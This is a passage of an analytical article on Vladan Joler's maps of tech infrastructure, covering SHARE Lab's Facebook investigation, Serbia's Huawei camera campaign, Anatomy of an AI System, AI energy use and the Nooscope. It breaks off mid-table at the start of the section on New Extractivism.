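# Vladan Joler's maps of AI's material, labour and power infrastructure

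## How Joler makes a map, and the Facebook investigation

Vladan Joler is a Serbian artist and researcher who draws very large diagrams of the mines, factories, workers, data flows, companies and state bodies on which a social network or an AI product depends. The best known, *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018, with the AI scholar Kate Crawford), maps a single Amazon smart speaker. Most of the works have co-authors. Museums show the diagrams as art, and teachers use them in class.

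Joler was a student from 1996 to 2000, under the government of Slobodan Milošević, and remembers protesting more than studying. In Moreschi's profile *Vladan Jorlan vectorizes our tragedy* (2026), he recalls a festival that turned into civil disobedience and then into the revolution. Afterwards he hacked computer games and made art out of them. He later co-founded the SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group, in 2011 by his own account and in 2012 by others. In an interview, Joler and Minichbauer's *Quantification Madness* (2018), he says it began as a series of gatherings for up to 2,000 internet activists. It then became an organisation of lawyers, media theorists and forensic technicians who helped Serbian journalists under online attack. Some members wanted to do more research and formed SHARE Lab, the investigation group where Joler developed his way of making maps. He has coordinated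 it since 2015, according to the critic Domenico Quaranta in *A time panorama* (2024).

### Critical cartography and the counter-map

Joler calls his practice critical cartography, which means making and analysing maps from the view that maps reflect and serve power and are never neutral. His reason for using the term is mostly historical. In an interview with Ábris Gryllus, *Calculating Empires, Fog of War, Zelda and Navigating in Post-Ideological Networks* (2024), he argues that states and armies have drawn most maps, and that they did so to assert their claim to what they held. He places himself outside those institutions, as one person exploring unknown structures with a small torch.

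A counter-map uses the visual language of official maps to tell a story that those in power do not tell. Joler compares the tactic to that of Laibach and Neue Slowenische Kunst, Yugoslav art groups that adopted the style of authoritarian power to criticise it. Activists and local communities also have an older tradition of drawing maps to expose and resist control. The curator Daphne Dragona places Joler's work in that tradition in the opening essay of his book, which We Make Money Not Art's *BLACK BOX CARTOGRAPHY. A critical cartography of the Internet and beyond* reviews.

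Joler's group has to work with whatever a company publishes, leaks or fails to hide, whereas an official mapmaker, such as a military general staff, can send out surveyors. Much of the group's method is a response to this lack of access.

### From one packet to a map

Joler usually starts with something small, such as the packet, a small unit of data, that pressing a key can send from a computer into the network. He told Moreschi that after 15 years of trying to find out what happens to it, he still does not know.

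SHARE Lab used measurements to investigate that question in its early series *Invisible Infrastructures* (2015). For one study, the group recorded the cookies (small tracking files) that outside companies had placed on the 50 websites people in Serbia visited most. It found 174 different cookies from 87 companies, an average of seven per site. Google had cookies on 90% of the sites and Facebook on 46%, as the group reported in SHARE Foundation's *Immaterial Labour and Data Harvesting* (2016). The group applied the same approach to Hacking Team, a seller of surveillance software, in another investigation. It analysed email metadata (who wrote to whom, and when) with methods it supposed the US National Security Agency also uses.

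Joler described his process to Gryllus. First he finds a way to extract data from a system. Next he draws the data, because until then they are only numbers. He waits until the drawing is in front of him to ask what it means. Later he added sources other than measured data, such as books, historical documents and theory.

Joler stopped believing that the drawing step was neutral. Someone has to decide what to group, enlarge and leave out, and each decision changes what a viewer sees. He concluded that a person who visualises data is telling a story, and he now calls the practice "cartographic storytelling". An earlier interview, We Make Money Not Art's *Exploitation Forensics. Interview with Vladan Joler* (2017), suggests that necessity contributed to this shift as well as conviction. SHARE Lab had meant to analyse Facebook quantitatively but gave up because the company collected too many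 kinds of data for the group to handle. The group read documents instead, and Joler called the results cognitive maps rather than data visualisations.

Joler also told Moreschi that "the map is a methodology," meaning that he thinks by drawing rather than illustrating research he has already finished. The Facebook map makes this believable. He drew it almost entirely by hand, and a map of that complexity can take months. He values the slowness because it makes him consider each detail. If a box has nothing leading into it, for example, he has to ask where it comes from. But he still needs some way to check the answers, and that proved to be the hard part with Facebook.

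### Facebook Algorithmic Factory

SHARE Lab published *Facebook Algorithmic Factory* as a large diagram with three essays. The SHARE Foundation's copies of the first two essays are dated 21 and 20 August 2016, and the V&A's record for *Anatomy of an AI System* also dates the work to 2016, though Quaranta gives 2017. Joler did the research, data collection and drawing. Andrej Petrovski, who has a degree in cyber forensics, shared the research and writing, and Kristian Lukic and Jan Krasni contributed.

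Joler told Minichbauer that the group wanted to test whether outsiders could audit such a complex system at all. Facebook was a black box, meaning that people could see its inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. So the group listed every input and output it could find, then tried to describe what happened in between.

| Stage | Evidence open to outsiders | What the diagram shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
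| Collection | Facebook's data policy; every input field on the site; cookies on other sites; phone permissions; policies of companies Facebook owned; partner lists; a 2011 audit report on Facebook Ireland | Streams of data from users, devices, other websites and data brokers |
| Storage and processing | Facebook's patents; documentation of the interface for outside developers | Four databases, the "social graph" and a handful of algorithms |
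| Targeting | The form that advertisers fill in to buy an advertisement | The categories into which Facebook sorts people for sale |

Facebook's data collection begins with what people do on the site, such as liking, commenting, uploading and checking in. SHARE Lab separated these actions from the profile details that users type in, which rarely change and are often false. Phones added location, contacts and call logs. By SHARE Lab's count, Facebook owned seven other companies at the time, including WhatsApp and Instagram. It also took in data from brokers such as Datalogix, which held records of supermarket loyalty-card purchases.

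The second essay, SHARE Foundation's *Human Data Banks and Algorithmic Labour* (2016), describes how Facebook stores the data. One database, the Action Store, records each click. A second holds content such as posts and photos, a third holds connections, and a fourth holds user profiles. The content and connections together make up the social graph, in which every person, photo, place and event is a node and every relation between two of them is an edge. When a user likes a photo, Facebook adds an edge of the type "like" between the user's node and the photo's. Anyone else who liked the same photo is now two steps away from that user, and an algorithm can use that link. In one procedure, Facebook starts with a group of users who share an attribute, follows random paths through their connections, and estimates which of their contacts share it too.

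Phone location gives the clearest example of a full path through the diagram. A method called routine estimation, which Facebook described in a patent document, takes the positions a phone reports at hourly intervals and looks for repeats, such as the same place at the same hour on the same weekday. It groups the repeats into clusters and labels each with a place, then uses the labels to infer where someone lives and works and whether they go to the gym. SHARE Lab connected this location data to the far end of the diagram, where advertisers could choose to reach commuters, people who were travelling at that moment, or people who had returned from a trip one or two weeks before.

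Other paths lead to more sensitive categories. One patent covers a way to estimate household income from jobs, education, purchases and the brands visible in a user's photos. The advertising form let advertisers select US users by political leaning and by what Facebook called "ethnic affinity".

The word "factory" reflects an argument about digital labour, a term that covers all the work behind digital products, including people's unpaid use of them. SHARE Lab multiplied more than a billion users by some 20 minutes a day to get over 300 million hours of free work daily. Facebook's 2015 revenue was $17.93 billion, or roughly 16 US cents for each hour of use. This calculation doesn't establish whether scrolling counts as work, and the essays are inconsistent on the point. They describe users as workers, but also as raw material on which algorithms do the main work. Joler granted in the We Make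 Money Not Art interview that one can dispute the word "exploitation", since people join voluntarily. But he said people who stayed out were increasingly at a disadvantage, for instance when officials check a visa applicant's Facebook account.

### What a patent cannot prove

The figure of 8,000 patents that often accompanies the work is the size of the collection. According to the second essay, the group found "around 8000" patents that Facebook had registered. But Joler spoke in 2017 of going through hundreds of them, and the essay discusses about ten.

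A patent gives its holder a legal claim to a method, but companies patent things they never build, sometimes only to keep rivals away. Some of the documents SHARE Lab used were not yet patents, such as the one on routine estimation, which is a published international application. The third essay, SHARE Lab's *Quantified Lives on Discount*, adds that Facebook had probably replaced many of the methods already, and that the public sees a filing only about two years after the company submits it.

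The same essay says that the side of its targeting diagrams linking advertising categories to data and algorithms is "based only on our assumptions". Some of these assumptions are much stronger than others. Users state their gender in their profile and advertisers can select by gender, so that link is nearly certain. For commuters, the data and the category are both visible, and a patent document shows that Facebook had worked out a way to get from the data to the category. For ethnic affinity, the group had the category and Facebook's explanation that it reflected how people used the site and what they shared. The group guessed that the company analysed social connections, and asked how African-American and Asian-American users could differ in their use of Facebook in ways a machine could track.

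SHARE Lab had planned to take measurements that might have shown which guesses were right. Joler told Minichbauer that this failed because the first visit to any website contaminates the test environment, and because there were too many inputs for anyone outside Facebook to tell which had produced a given result.

The two ends of the map are well supported, and the middle is a reconstruction. Even without the patents, it is clear that Facebook gathered data far beyond its own site and sold access to people by traits that many of them had never declared. For the middle, the fairest reading is probably the one in the review of Joler's book, that the group read the patents for the thinking behind them and did not take them literally. An application to patent income estimation is decent evidence that Facebook's engineers had thought about estimating income, but poor evidence of what ran on the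 company's servers in August 2016.

Joler has come to much the same view. He told Minichbauer that the result is "more of a symbolic map" than an accurate one. Its parts date from different periods, and the whole process probably never looked as he had drawn it at any one time. The third essay compares the map's precision with that of ancient world maps, illustrated by Fra Mauro's from around 1450. It then calls even this comparison optimistic, because Facebook changed daily, unlike coastlines. Joler later lost faith in algorithmic transparency altogether.

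### Borrowed models and the look of objectivity

SHARE Lab named its influences in *The Human Fabric of the Facebook Pyramid* (2017), a follow-up study of the company's staff and directors. Three of them come from art. Mark Lombardi was an American conceptual artist who drew the ties between financial and political interests by hand. *They Rule*, which Josh On began in 2001, is an interactive website that shows which people sit on the boards of several large US companies. Bureau d'études, a Paris duo, makes wall-sized charts of political and economic systems. The group also named LittleSis, a project that charts ties among the powerful, and took part of its method from actor-network theory, a sociological approach that Bruno Latour helped to develop. The theory treats everything in the social and natural worlds as part of shifting networks of relations. Under this approach, a mapmaker can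 put a person, a patent and a database on the same map and connect them with the same kind of line.

A line in the *Pyramid* charts of Facebook's leadership usually stands for something on the public record. For example, Peter Thiel sat on Facebook's board and had co-founded Palantir, a data analysis company whose clients included US intelligence agencies. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, had been chief of staff to a US Treasury secretary. Anyone can check these ties, but they do not show that anybody used them to influence a decision. The part on ordinary employees is weaker. It draws on only 1,000 LinkedIn profiles, while Facebook had 12,691 employees in 2015, and SHARE Lab warned that it could not verify the profiles. *Facebook Algorithmic Factory* looks similar to the *Pyramid* charts, but a line in it may stand for a guess.

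The most serious objection to the method is that a diagram looks like a record of facts even when it is a story someone has chosen to tell. Joler told Gryllus that people often take anything resembling a data visualisation for objective truth, and that he plays with this expectation when he puts ideas and criticism into diagram form.

The admission means Joler can't be accused of claiming neutrality, but it does little to help people looking at the map. Only those who have read the interview know about it, and the effect he describes is strongest on those who haven't. His position is also awkward, because if official maps mislead by looking neutral, a counter-map that persuades by looking neutral relies on the same trust. Quaranta raises a related problem with Joler's later work, that maps have themselves been tools of conquest, and finds no easy solution.

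SHARE Lab's sources are a better defence. The lab listed them stage by stage in the first essay, and it usually exhibited the map with a pile of printed Facebook patents for visitors to go through and a video guide by Katarzyna Szymielewicz of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. A sceptic can retrace much of the work. To meet the objection, though, the map would need to mark each link as observed, documented or inferred. A general warning in an accompanying essay is a weak substitute, particularly when the map hangs in a gallery at four metres by three.

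### Thousands of Cameras

The SHARE Foundation also used mapping in a campaign about surveillance cameras, which volunteers could check for themselves on the street. In early 2019 Serbia's interior minister and police director announced that they would install 1,000 cameras from the Chinese company Huawei in Belgrade, with face and licence-plate recognition. The authorities disclosed neither the price nor the technical scope, and refused many of the foundation's requests for information. The foundation's director, Danilo Krivokapić, describes the campaign in *Starting the Debate on Facial Recognition* (2022). The first useful information came from a case study of the project on Huawei's own website. The foundation publicised it, and the page was gone the next day.

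The campaign, *Hiljade kamera* ("Thousands of Cameras"), then asked the public to find the cameras. Its website opened in May 2020, according to Global Voices' *Documentary exposes the threat of facial recognition surveillance in Serbia* (2020). Volunteers reported locations, and the foundation published a map of the verified ones with each camera's technical features. Krivokapić writes that the map differed starkly from the modest list the police had issued. Gomez (2021) reported for Euronews that activists had located at least 1,200 smart cameras by July 2021.

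This map had a firmer basis than the Facebook one, because anyone who doubted a point on it could go and look at the pole. But a camera's position and model do not show what software the police run on the footage. The authorities admitted that the cameras were capable of facial recognition, according to CEPA's *A Disturbing Marriage*, though they told Gomez that no such software was in use. Petrovski responded with a diagram of what he said was the government's surveillance platform, which, like Facebook's system, outsiders could not inspect.

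Documents helped more on the legal side. Statewatch's *Serbia: Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade* records that the SHARE Foundation and two other Serbian groups examined the interior ministry's assessment of the system's risks to personal data and concluded that it did not meet the legal conditions. In late summer 2021 the foundation noticed a little-publicised consultation, about to close, on a police law that would have legalised mass biometric surveillance. It gathered reactions from members of the European Parliament and international rights groups, and within two days the government withdrew the draft. A second draft followed in December 2022. According to SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws*, it would have let police search biometric data in real time and go back through stored data to identify people or trace their movements.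 Global Voices' *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia* (2023) reported that the government dropped this draft on 26 December, this time on the initiative of the prime minister, Ana Brnabić.

It is hard to say how much of this the map achieved. Krivokapić, who has an interest in the answer, admits that pandemic restrictions made it difficult to gauge the campaign's reach. An appeal for money passed its first goal in under a week, which suggests people were paying attention. The National Convention on the European Union's *Joint Comments on the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2026) also attribute both withdrawals to public pressure. The map most likely helped make the cameras a public issue, and the foundation could then rouse people quickly when the drafts appeared. The map did not stop the installation. In January 2022 Serbia was planning to deploy 8,100 Huawei cameras, most of them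 in Belgrade, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition vendor Huawei digs deeper into strategic Serbia*. Biometric surveillance still had no legal basis in 2024, but the authorities had kept putting up cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Serbia's surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit*.

From 3 to 24 April 2026, the interior ministry held a public debate on a third draft of the police law and a separate draft on processing personal data in internal affairs. The National Convention, a civil-society platform that follows Serbia's EU accession, said this left only 14 working days to discuss the police law's almost 300 articles. It also objected, among other things, that the police law would allow long restrictions on movement and assembly without adequate judicial oversight. The ministry accepted few changes and did not publish a revised text when it reported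 on the debate on 12 May.

Serbia is preparing two more laws. On 30 July 2026 the justice ministry published a draft data protection law with new rules on video surveillance and biometric identification, which the lawyer Petar Mijatovic outlines in *Serbia's draft Personal Data Protection Law*. The government has promised an AI law by the end of the year, but in early October it had only a working version. In *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri*, published by the weekly Vreme, Ana Toskić Cvetinović of Partners Serbia, one of the groups that had examined the camera system, says this version lacks independent oversight because the government would appoint the new AI agency's director and approve its budget.

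## Anatomy of an AI System and the idea that AI is immaterial

Joler's Facebook map traced one company's handling of data. *Anatomy of an AI System*, which he and Kate Crawford published in September 2018, also traces the hardware, from the mine to the scrapyard. It examines the Amazon Echo, a small speaker that people control by talking to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The work consists of a map and an essay in 21 parts. Crawford, then a researcher at New York University and Microsoft, had co-founded the AI Now Institute, which published the work with SHARE Lab. The V&A in London first exhibited the work publicly, from 6 September to the end of 2018.

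### The cloud and extractivism

In a 2017 advertisement, Amazon explained Alexa's abilities with the line "Because Alexa is in the cloud, she is always getting smarter." Crawford and Joler quote it near the start of their essay. The line is a good example of the idea that AI is immaterial, software without mines, factories, power plants or workers. They argue that even a request to turn on the hall lights depends on "a vast planetary network" that includes minerals, human work and data.

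Crawford and Joler call this extractivism, a term they borrow from the theorists Sandro Mezzadra and Brett Neilson. It means taking raw materials, labour or data for profit while others bear the harm. Applying the term to data is more debatable than applying it to mining, because mining removes the ore, whereas people whose voices Amazon records still have their voices. Crawford and Joler answer that a dataset can remain public while a company owns the model it trained on that dataset. This is a fair point about who profits, but recording a voice and poisoning a river are very different harms, and their map uses the same triangle for both data collection and mining.

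The idea that AI is immaterial was easier to find in 2018, when *Anatomy of an AI System* was published, than it is now. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an overview by the International Energy Agency, reports that the combined capital budgets of five technology companies exceed global investment in oil and gas production. It also describes communities pushing back against data centres. The claim that AI has a physical side needs little defence today, but it is harder to say how large that side is and who bears its burdens.

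### How to read the map

The map follows the Echo through three stages, which Crawford and Joler call birth, life and death. The Earth is at both ends. From left to right, the map runs from the Earth's crust through mines, smelters, component makers, assembly plants and distributors to the Echo's owner. Further right, waste collectors, shippers, dismantlers and recyclers handle the discarded speaker, and whatever they can't reuse goes to landfill or an incinerator.

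The middle of the map also reads from top to bottom. The user is at the top, asking for the hall lights. A recording of the request travels through a home router and the internet's cables to an Amazon data centre. Software there turns the speech into text, matches the text to an action, and runs a "skill" (an app for Alexa). It then turns the reply into speech.

Below the data centre, the map shows the training of the neural network and the labelling of its training data. It places the source material for those data at the bottom. This material consists of things people have made, such as books, films, maps and patents, and records of people themselves, such as faces, medical tests, tax returns and wages. Crawford and Joler say this dependence on a stock of human knowledge sets AI apart from other consumer technology.

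The left side repeats a triangle that Crawford and Joler adapted from Karl Marx and from Christian Fuchs, a theorist of digital labour. In Marx's scheme, labour power (the subject) works on the means of production (the object) to make a product. Fuchs linked such triangles so that the product of one becomes the resource of the next. Crawford and Joler add an owner who takes a profit, the waste each step leaves behind, and a list of problems.

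| Step | Who works | Resource | Product | Problems on the map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mining | Miners | Elements in the Earth's crust | Ore | Forced and child labour, conflict minerals |
| Smelting and refining | Smelter workers | Ore | Metal | Acidic and radioactive waste |
| Component making | Component makers | Metal | Components | Toxic waste, health hazards |
| Assembly | Assembly-line workers | Components | The Echo | Illegal working hours, crowded dormitories |

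*Anatomy of an AI System* acknowledges that a row of triangles makes the steps look separate, although each one contains all the earlier ones. Someone who fits a chip into an Echo is handling the results of the miner's, the smelter's and the chip maker's work. The essay suggests using a Sierpinski triangle instead, a large triangle made of smaller triangles, which are themselves made of smaller ones. The smallest would hold the miner and the ore, and the largest would hold all of Amazon, with its founder Jeff Bezos at the tip. This works as an image of accumulated labour but not as a model, because a real Sierpinski triangle has a fixed ratio between its levels and the essay gives no figure for how much value passes from one level to the next.

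Fuchs's broad notion of digital labour lets "Anatomy of an AI System" place a miner, a programmer and the user in the same chain. It compares the user to the chimera, a mythical beast made of several animals. The Echo's owner is a consumer because they bought the device, a resource because Amazon keeps their voice recordings, and a worker because their reactions help train the system. If someone repeats or rewords a question, Amazon can infer that Alexa got it wrong the first time. The map labels this role "Unpaid trainer of AIs".

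The essay does not separately explain the fourth identity, the user as product, though another label on the map describes the user as an object of analysis and targeting. Early press coverage discussed the user as worker instead. In 2018, Axios told readers of *What we're reading* that Echo owners and Amazon work for each other, and that Amazon benefits more.

### A dollar a day and $275 million a day

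A vertical scale on the left of the map shows average monthly pay, from zero to $16,200. Landfill workers in India and underground miners in the Congo are near the bottom, close to Facebook content moderators in the Philippines. American engineers and managers are near the top. The user's unpaid labour is on the scale too.

The essay's best-known comparison is between the incomes of cobalt miners and Bezos. Amnesty International found that people digging cobalt earned the equivalent of one dollar a day, and documented children as young as seven in the mines. Bezos made an average of $275 million a day in the first five months of 2018. At a dollar a day, a miner would have to work about 753,000 years without a day off to earn that much, which Crawford and Joler round down to "more than 700,000 years".

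The division is correct, but the two figures measure different things. The dollar is a wage. The $275 million comes from the Bloomberg Billionaires Index, which estimates net worth. Bezos's net worth consisted mostly of Amazon shares, and nobody paid him the $275 million. The same method would give him a negative income on any day when the shares fell enough.

The cobalt example also applies only loosely to the Echo. Amnesty's findings concern cobalt in lithium batteries, while the Echo runs on mains power and needs a battery only for a separate mobile base. The link between AI and batteries has probably grown stronger since. The IEA expects data centres to hold 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030, because training and running AI models makes the centres' power demand swing sharply.

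The map's own pay scale gives a sounder comparison because it compares wages with wages, and the gap is still extreme. A miner on a dollar a day would have to work every day for about 44 years to earn one month's pay at the top of the scale. The Bezos figure also shows the effect of ownership, since his wealth rises with the value of the company and a miner's pay does not.

### Why a full account is almost impossible

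Intel needed more than four years to understand its supply chain well enough to be sure that its microprocessors contained no tantalum from the Congo. It was tracing only one metal, but it had more than 19,000 suppliers in over 100 countries, and those suppliers had suppliers of their own. Further back in the chain, traders buy ore from legal and illegal mines and sell it to smelters, which often melt it together with recycled metal. After that, it is nearly impossible to tell where the metal came from.

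Crawford and Joler use Intel's case to explain why they think fully accounting for an Echo's costs is almost impossible. They extend the idea of the black box from algorithms to the supply chain, which even the company at the end of it may not understand. According to the map, a single iPhone contains about 75 elements, so a complete account would mean repeating Intel's exercise many times.

Intel did get its answer, though. As a large customer, it could press its suppliers for information, which a researcher or an Echo owner can't do. So the case is good evidence that outsiders can't produce a full account, but weaker evidence that it's impossible for companies.

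The left side of the map is best read as a diagram of how electronics companies in general make things, rather than as a literal record of Amazon's supply chain. *Anatomy of an AI System* draws its evidence on supply chains largely from Intel, Apple, Philips and Dell, and doesn't name a mine or smelter that supplied Amazon.

### Connections without quantities

A line on the map means that one thing depends on another. It doesn't show how much. The list of problems for internet infrastructure, for example, includes surveillance, data retention, energy consumption and sharks, all in the same lettering. (Sharks have a reputation for biting undersea cables.)

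*Anatomy of an AI System* gives many numbers, but most of them describe a whole industry. It reports that shipping produces 3.1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, but not how much of the cargo is related to AI. It also reports that refining one ton of rare earths produces 75,000 litres of acidic water and a ton of radioactive residue, or 75 millilitres and one gram for each gram of metal. Readers could calculate the waste per Echo speaker if they knew the weight of the rare earths in it. The essay doesn't give that weight, and says trade secrets make it hard to find out which minerals go where.

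At least one number in "Anatomy of an AI System" is wrong. In a passage on gutta-percha, the tree latex that insulated Victorian telegraph cables, "Anatomy of an AI System" states that a mature tree yielded about 300 grams and that a single ton took around 900,000 trees. At 300 grams a tree, a ton takes about 3,300. The larger figure is roughly right for all 250 tons in the first transatlantic cable. The point about deforestation still holds, but this kind of error is easy to miss when a number is used to convey enormous scale.

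For these reasons, the map can't show whether AI causes a large or a tiny share of the harm at any of the places the map connects, or whether giving up an Echo would make a noticeable difference to anyone. It can still refute the claim that AI has no material basis, since one real mine or power plant is enough to do so.

### What the energy figures add

The map labels energy and water consumption but gives no amounts. The essay says precise figures were hard to get, and cites a Greenpeace complaint that Amazon's cloud business published almost nothing. Better electricity figures now exist, but they are for chatbots rather than the Alexa of 2018.

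Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). The figure includes idle machines and data-centre overheads such as cooling. A narrower method that Google used for comparison gives 0.10. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours for very large models and concluded that widely cited estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. Both companies have an interest in reporting low numbers, but an independent estimate by the research group Epoch AI was also around 0.3.

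Crawford and Joler write that a voice command takes many magnitudes more resources than flicking a switch. On these figures, they are right about the energy. A prompt of 0.24 watt-hours uses 864 joules, while flicking a switch takes less than one. A 10-watt bulb uses as much electricity as the prompt in under a minute and a half, so the power bill depends more on how long the light stays on than on how it was switched on.

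Other uses of AI need far more energy. Oviedo and colleagues found that the median rises to 3.91 watt-hours for queries 15 times longer than usual. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the data researcher Hannah Ritchie uses a figure of about 100 watt-hours for one task by an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out several steps by itself. Giving agents 24 such tasks a day would use 2.4 kilowatt-hours, around 7% of an average American's daily electricity use. Kauf (2026), in the slides *Key questions on energy and AI* for the IEA, attributes the expected growth in AI's energy use to new modes such as agents, since simple text uses so little.

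*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects to calling a query's energy use negligible because small amounts add up, and cites earlier work showing that most organisations use more energy running models than training them. The IEA estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projects that they will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3%. Most of today's total is for services other than AI. Ritchie estimates that AI alone used about 0.5% of the world's electricity.

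Half a per cent is modest for something Crawford and Joler describe as consuming "enormous amounts of energy". But that is a global average, and data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's. Companies are building 21 large AI data centres in the United States, and Kauf notes that all but two are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. A planetary-scale map is poorly suited to showing these local differences, since its data centre could be anywhere.

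The figures best support Crawford and Joler's point about secrecy. Ritchie repeats a rough IEA calculation that 10 billion text queries a day to chatbots, at a generous one watt-hour each, would use 3.65 terawatt-hours a year. AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, so chatting would account for about 2%. Training accounts for little of the rest, because even some of the largest models reportedly took less than one terawatt-hour each. Ritchie suspects that the remainder goes mostly to AI inside search engines, advertising, social media and office software. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because the companies don't publish a breakdown.

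Analysts estimate data centres' total electricity use from server shipments and the power that servers draw. Even so, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* acknowledged "substantial uncertainty" about how much data centres currently consume. Outsiders can now estimate the total fairly well, which they could hardly do in 2018, but they still can't tell what most of the electricity is used for.

### Data work and Alexa's Body

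The map divides the people who prepare training data into groups. Some don't know they are doing it, such as web users who pick out street signs to prove they are human. Others are volunteers, interns, professionals, outsourced staff in poorer countries, or crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. According to the essay, Amazon set up this marketplace after its software failed to find duplicate product pages on its website and its engineers turned to people instead.

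The map doesn't show how many people do this work or for how long, so a viewer can't tell how much of it one command depends on. The essay nevertheless concludes that technology runs on "the exploitation of human bodies" at every level. In Marx's sense, exploitation can include an engineer on $15,000 a month, whose work may earn the company more than it pays them. In the everyday sense, it includes the child in the cobalt mine but not the engineer. Crawford and Joler rely on Marx's sense to make the claim this broad, but its moral force comes from the everyday sense.

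The anthropologist Johannes Bruder starts from the map in *Alexa's Body*, a chapter of the book *Design Struggles* (2021). He thinks its strength is that it joins seemingly unrelated kinds of extraction into one body, in which each has a function. He then describes a part of that body the map barely covers, the technicians in data centres. They lift equipment weighing up to 40 pounds, read faults from the colours and rhythms of flashing lights, and may go a whole shift without speaking to anyone. One firm recruits army veterans for the job.

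Bruder blames interface design for keeping such people out of sight. When a device works smoothly, its owner has no reason to think of anyone else's labour. He doubts that telling people about it will be enough, which also challenges the map, since informing people is mainly what a map can do. He wants designers to disturb the smooth experience so that users feel part of the system and see that they share interests with its workers. He argues that designers are well placed to do this because companies can't do without them. He points to workers who have fooled productivity sensors and resisted surveillance tools together, and suggests that bugs, back doors and hidden kill switches could make life easier for workers in Amazon's warehouses and on Mechanical Turk.

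The proposal lacks detail. Bruder doesn't describe an interface that would do what he asks. A designer who built a secret back door would also risk dismissal and might open the system to attackers. Bruder's opening example is an Amazon advertisement in which a blind woman asks Alexa for the time and the weather. He points out that the advertisement has almost no dialogue, so blind people can't follow it, and he uses this as a metaphor for how little any user sees of Alexa. But the woman is also the kind of user who would lose most if designers made the speaker deliberately awkward to use, and Bruder doesn't discuss what she would get in return.

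## The Nooscope and New Extractivism compared with AI safety and AI ethics

The map of the Amazon Echo deals mostly with what surrounds an AI model, such as mines, factories and data centres. Joler turned to the model itself in *The Nooscope manifested* (Pasquinelli and Joler, 2020), a diagram and essay he made with the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli. The essay describes machine learning as an instrument for looking at knowledge, and the name "Nooscope" combines the Greek words for "knowledge" and "look". Moreschi calls the diagram Joler's map and the essay Pasquinelli's text, so the essay is weak evidence of what Joler alone thinks.

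### Machine learning as an optical instrument

The comparison with optics comes from the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who predicted in 1677 that a numerical language for concepts would strengthen the mind far more than lenses had strengthened the eye. Pasquinelli and Joler use the comparison without his optimism. They argue that machine learning distorts whatever people look at through it, as lenses do because none is perfectly smooth.

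The Nooscope describes an instrument with three parts. The training data are the object under observation, the learning algorithm is the device, and the statistical model is the resulting picture. The diagram shows information as a beam of light that starts from the data. The algorithm compresses the beam, and the model's lens bends it as it goes back out into the world. Human biases are on the left of the diagram and technical ones on the right.

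Distortion begins before anyone collects data, because a society's records already contain its inequalities. Pasquinelli and Joler call this historical bias. Dataset bias comes next, when people choose, format and label the data. Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures that became the standard test for image recognition. Its makers downloaded photographs from the web, took categories from a database of English words, and paid workers on Mechanical Turk a few cents per task to match the two. Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen later found about a hundred people in it under the category "failure, loser, nonstarter, unsuccessful person". A photograph can't show that someone is a failure, so a model trained on this category learns a prejudice.

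The learning algorithm adds a third kind of bias. It adjusts the model's parameters, which can number in the millions, in small steps until the output roughly fits the labels. A model that fits too closely recognises only the pictures it has already processed, while one that fits too loosely misses the pattern. A useful model has to discard detail, and Pasquinelli and Joler measure how much by comparing file sizes. The training pictures for Google's Inception v3 take up about 150 gigabytes, roughly 1,600 times as much as the finished model's 92 megabytes. This is a poor measure of distortion, because a model that only has to name objects can discard most of the detail in a photograph and still label it correctly.

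The Nooscope has a better example in dimensionality reduction. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings, such as "house" and "apartment", have similar lists. Each position in the list is a dimension. To save computing power, engineers merge the dimensions in which the data vary least. A trait that few people share may vary little across a population, so this step can erase a minority from the model without anyone intending it.

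People can sometimes see what a classifier has learnt. The Google engineer Alexander Mordvintsev ran an image classifier in reverse, so that it generated pictures of what it had learnt to recognise. Its pictures of dumbbells included a human arm, presumably because the training photographs usually showed somebody lifting them. The classifier had probably been using the arm to identify dumbbells correctly, which is not a reason a person would have given.

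### "Alien minds" and hidden workers

Pasquinelli and Joler use this account of machine learning to attack the idea of AI as an independent, "alien" intelligence. They argue that this idea hides both the growing power of technology companies, which increasingly act like independent states, and the workers who make AI look autonomous. They call these workers' labour "ghost work", a term from the researchers Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri. For example, crowdworkers in Venezuela, Brazil and Italy label the road scenes that German self-driving cars learn from.

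Later research supports the point about labour. In *Platform Extractivism*, Posada studied three data-work platforms operating in Venezuela and found that they had taken advantage of the country's economic instability to recruit vulnerable people. But it is less clear that talk of alien minds is what hides these workers. Bruder's explanation is that smooth interfaces give users no reason to think about anyone else's labour, and this would apply just as well if everyone called AI "statistics".

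In the essay, Pasquinelli and Joler also write that the human worker has never left AI's assembly line, yet they claim that an image-recognition error rate of 1% means software could replace roughly 99% of routine visual work, such as airport security. The first claim is a good reason to doubt the second, which doesn't follow from the error rate. If nobody knows in advance which bag the software will get wrong, a guard may still have to look at all of them.

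### The allegories of New Extractivism

Joler made *New Extractivism* alone, also in 2020, as a map with a guide in 33 entries, and later turned it into an animated film. It is mainly about large platforms such as Google and Facebook, and covers AI as part of how they operate. In *new extractivism*, Joler (2019) took the term's definition from the text he had written with Crawford about the Echo.

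Joler calls *New Extractivism* a big, messy assemblage in *Extractivisme (le nouvel)*, the French edition of the guide. The work follows an imaginary user who swims too close to a platform, falls in, and ends up in a cave. The names below come from the map itself (Joler, 2020).

| Allegory | What it stands for |
| --- | --- |
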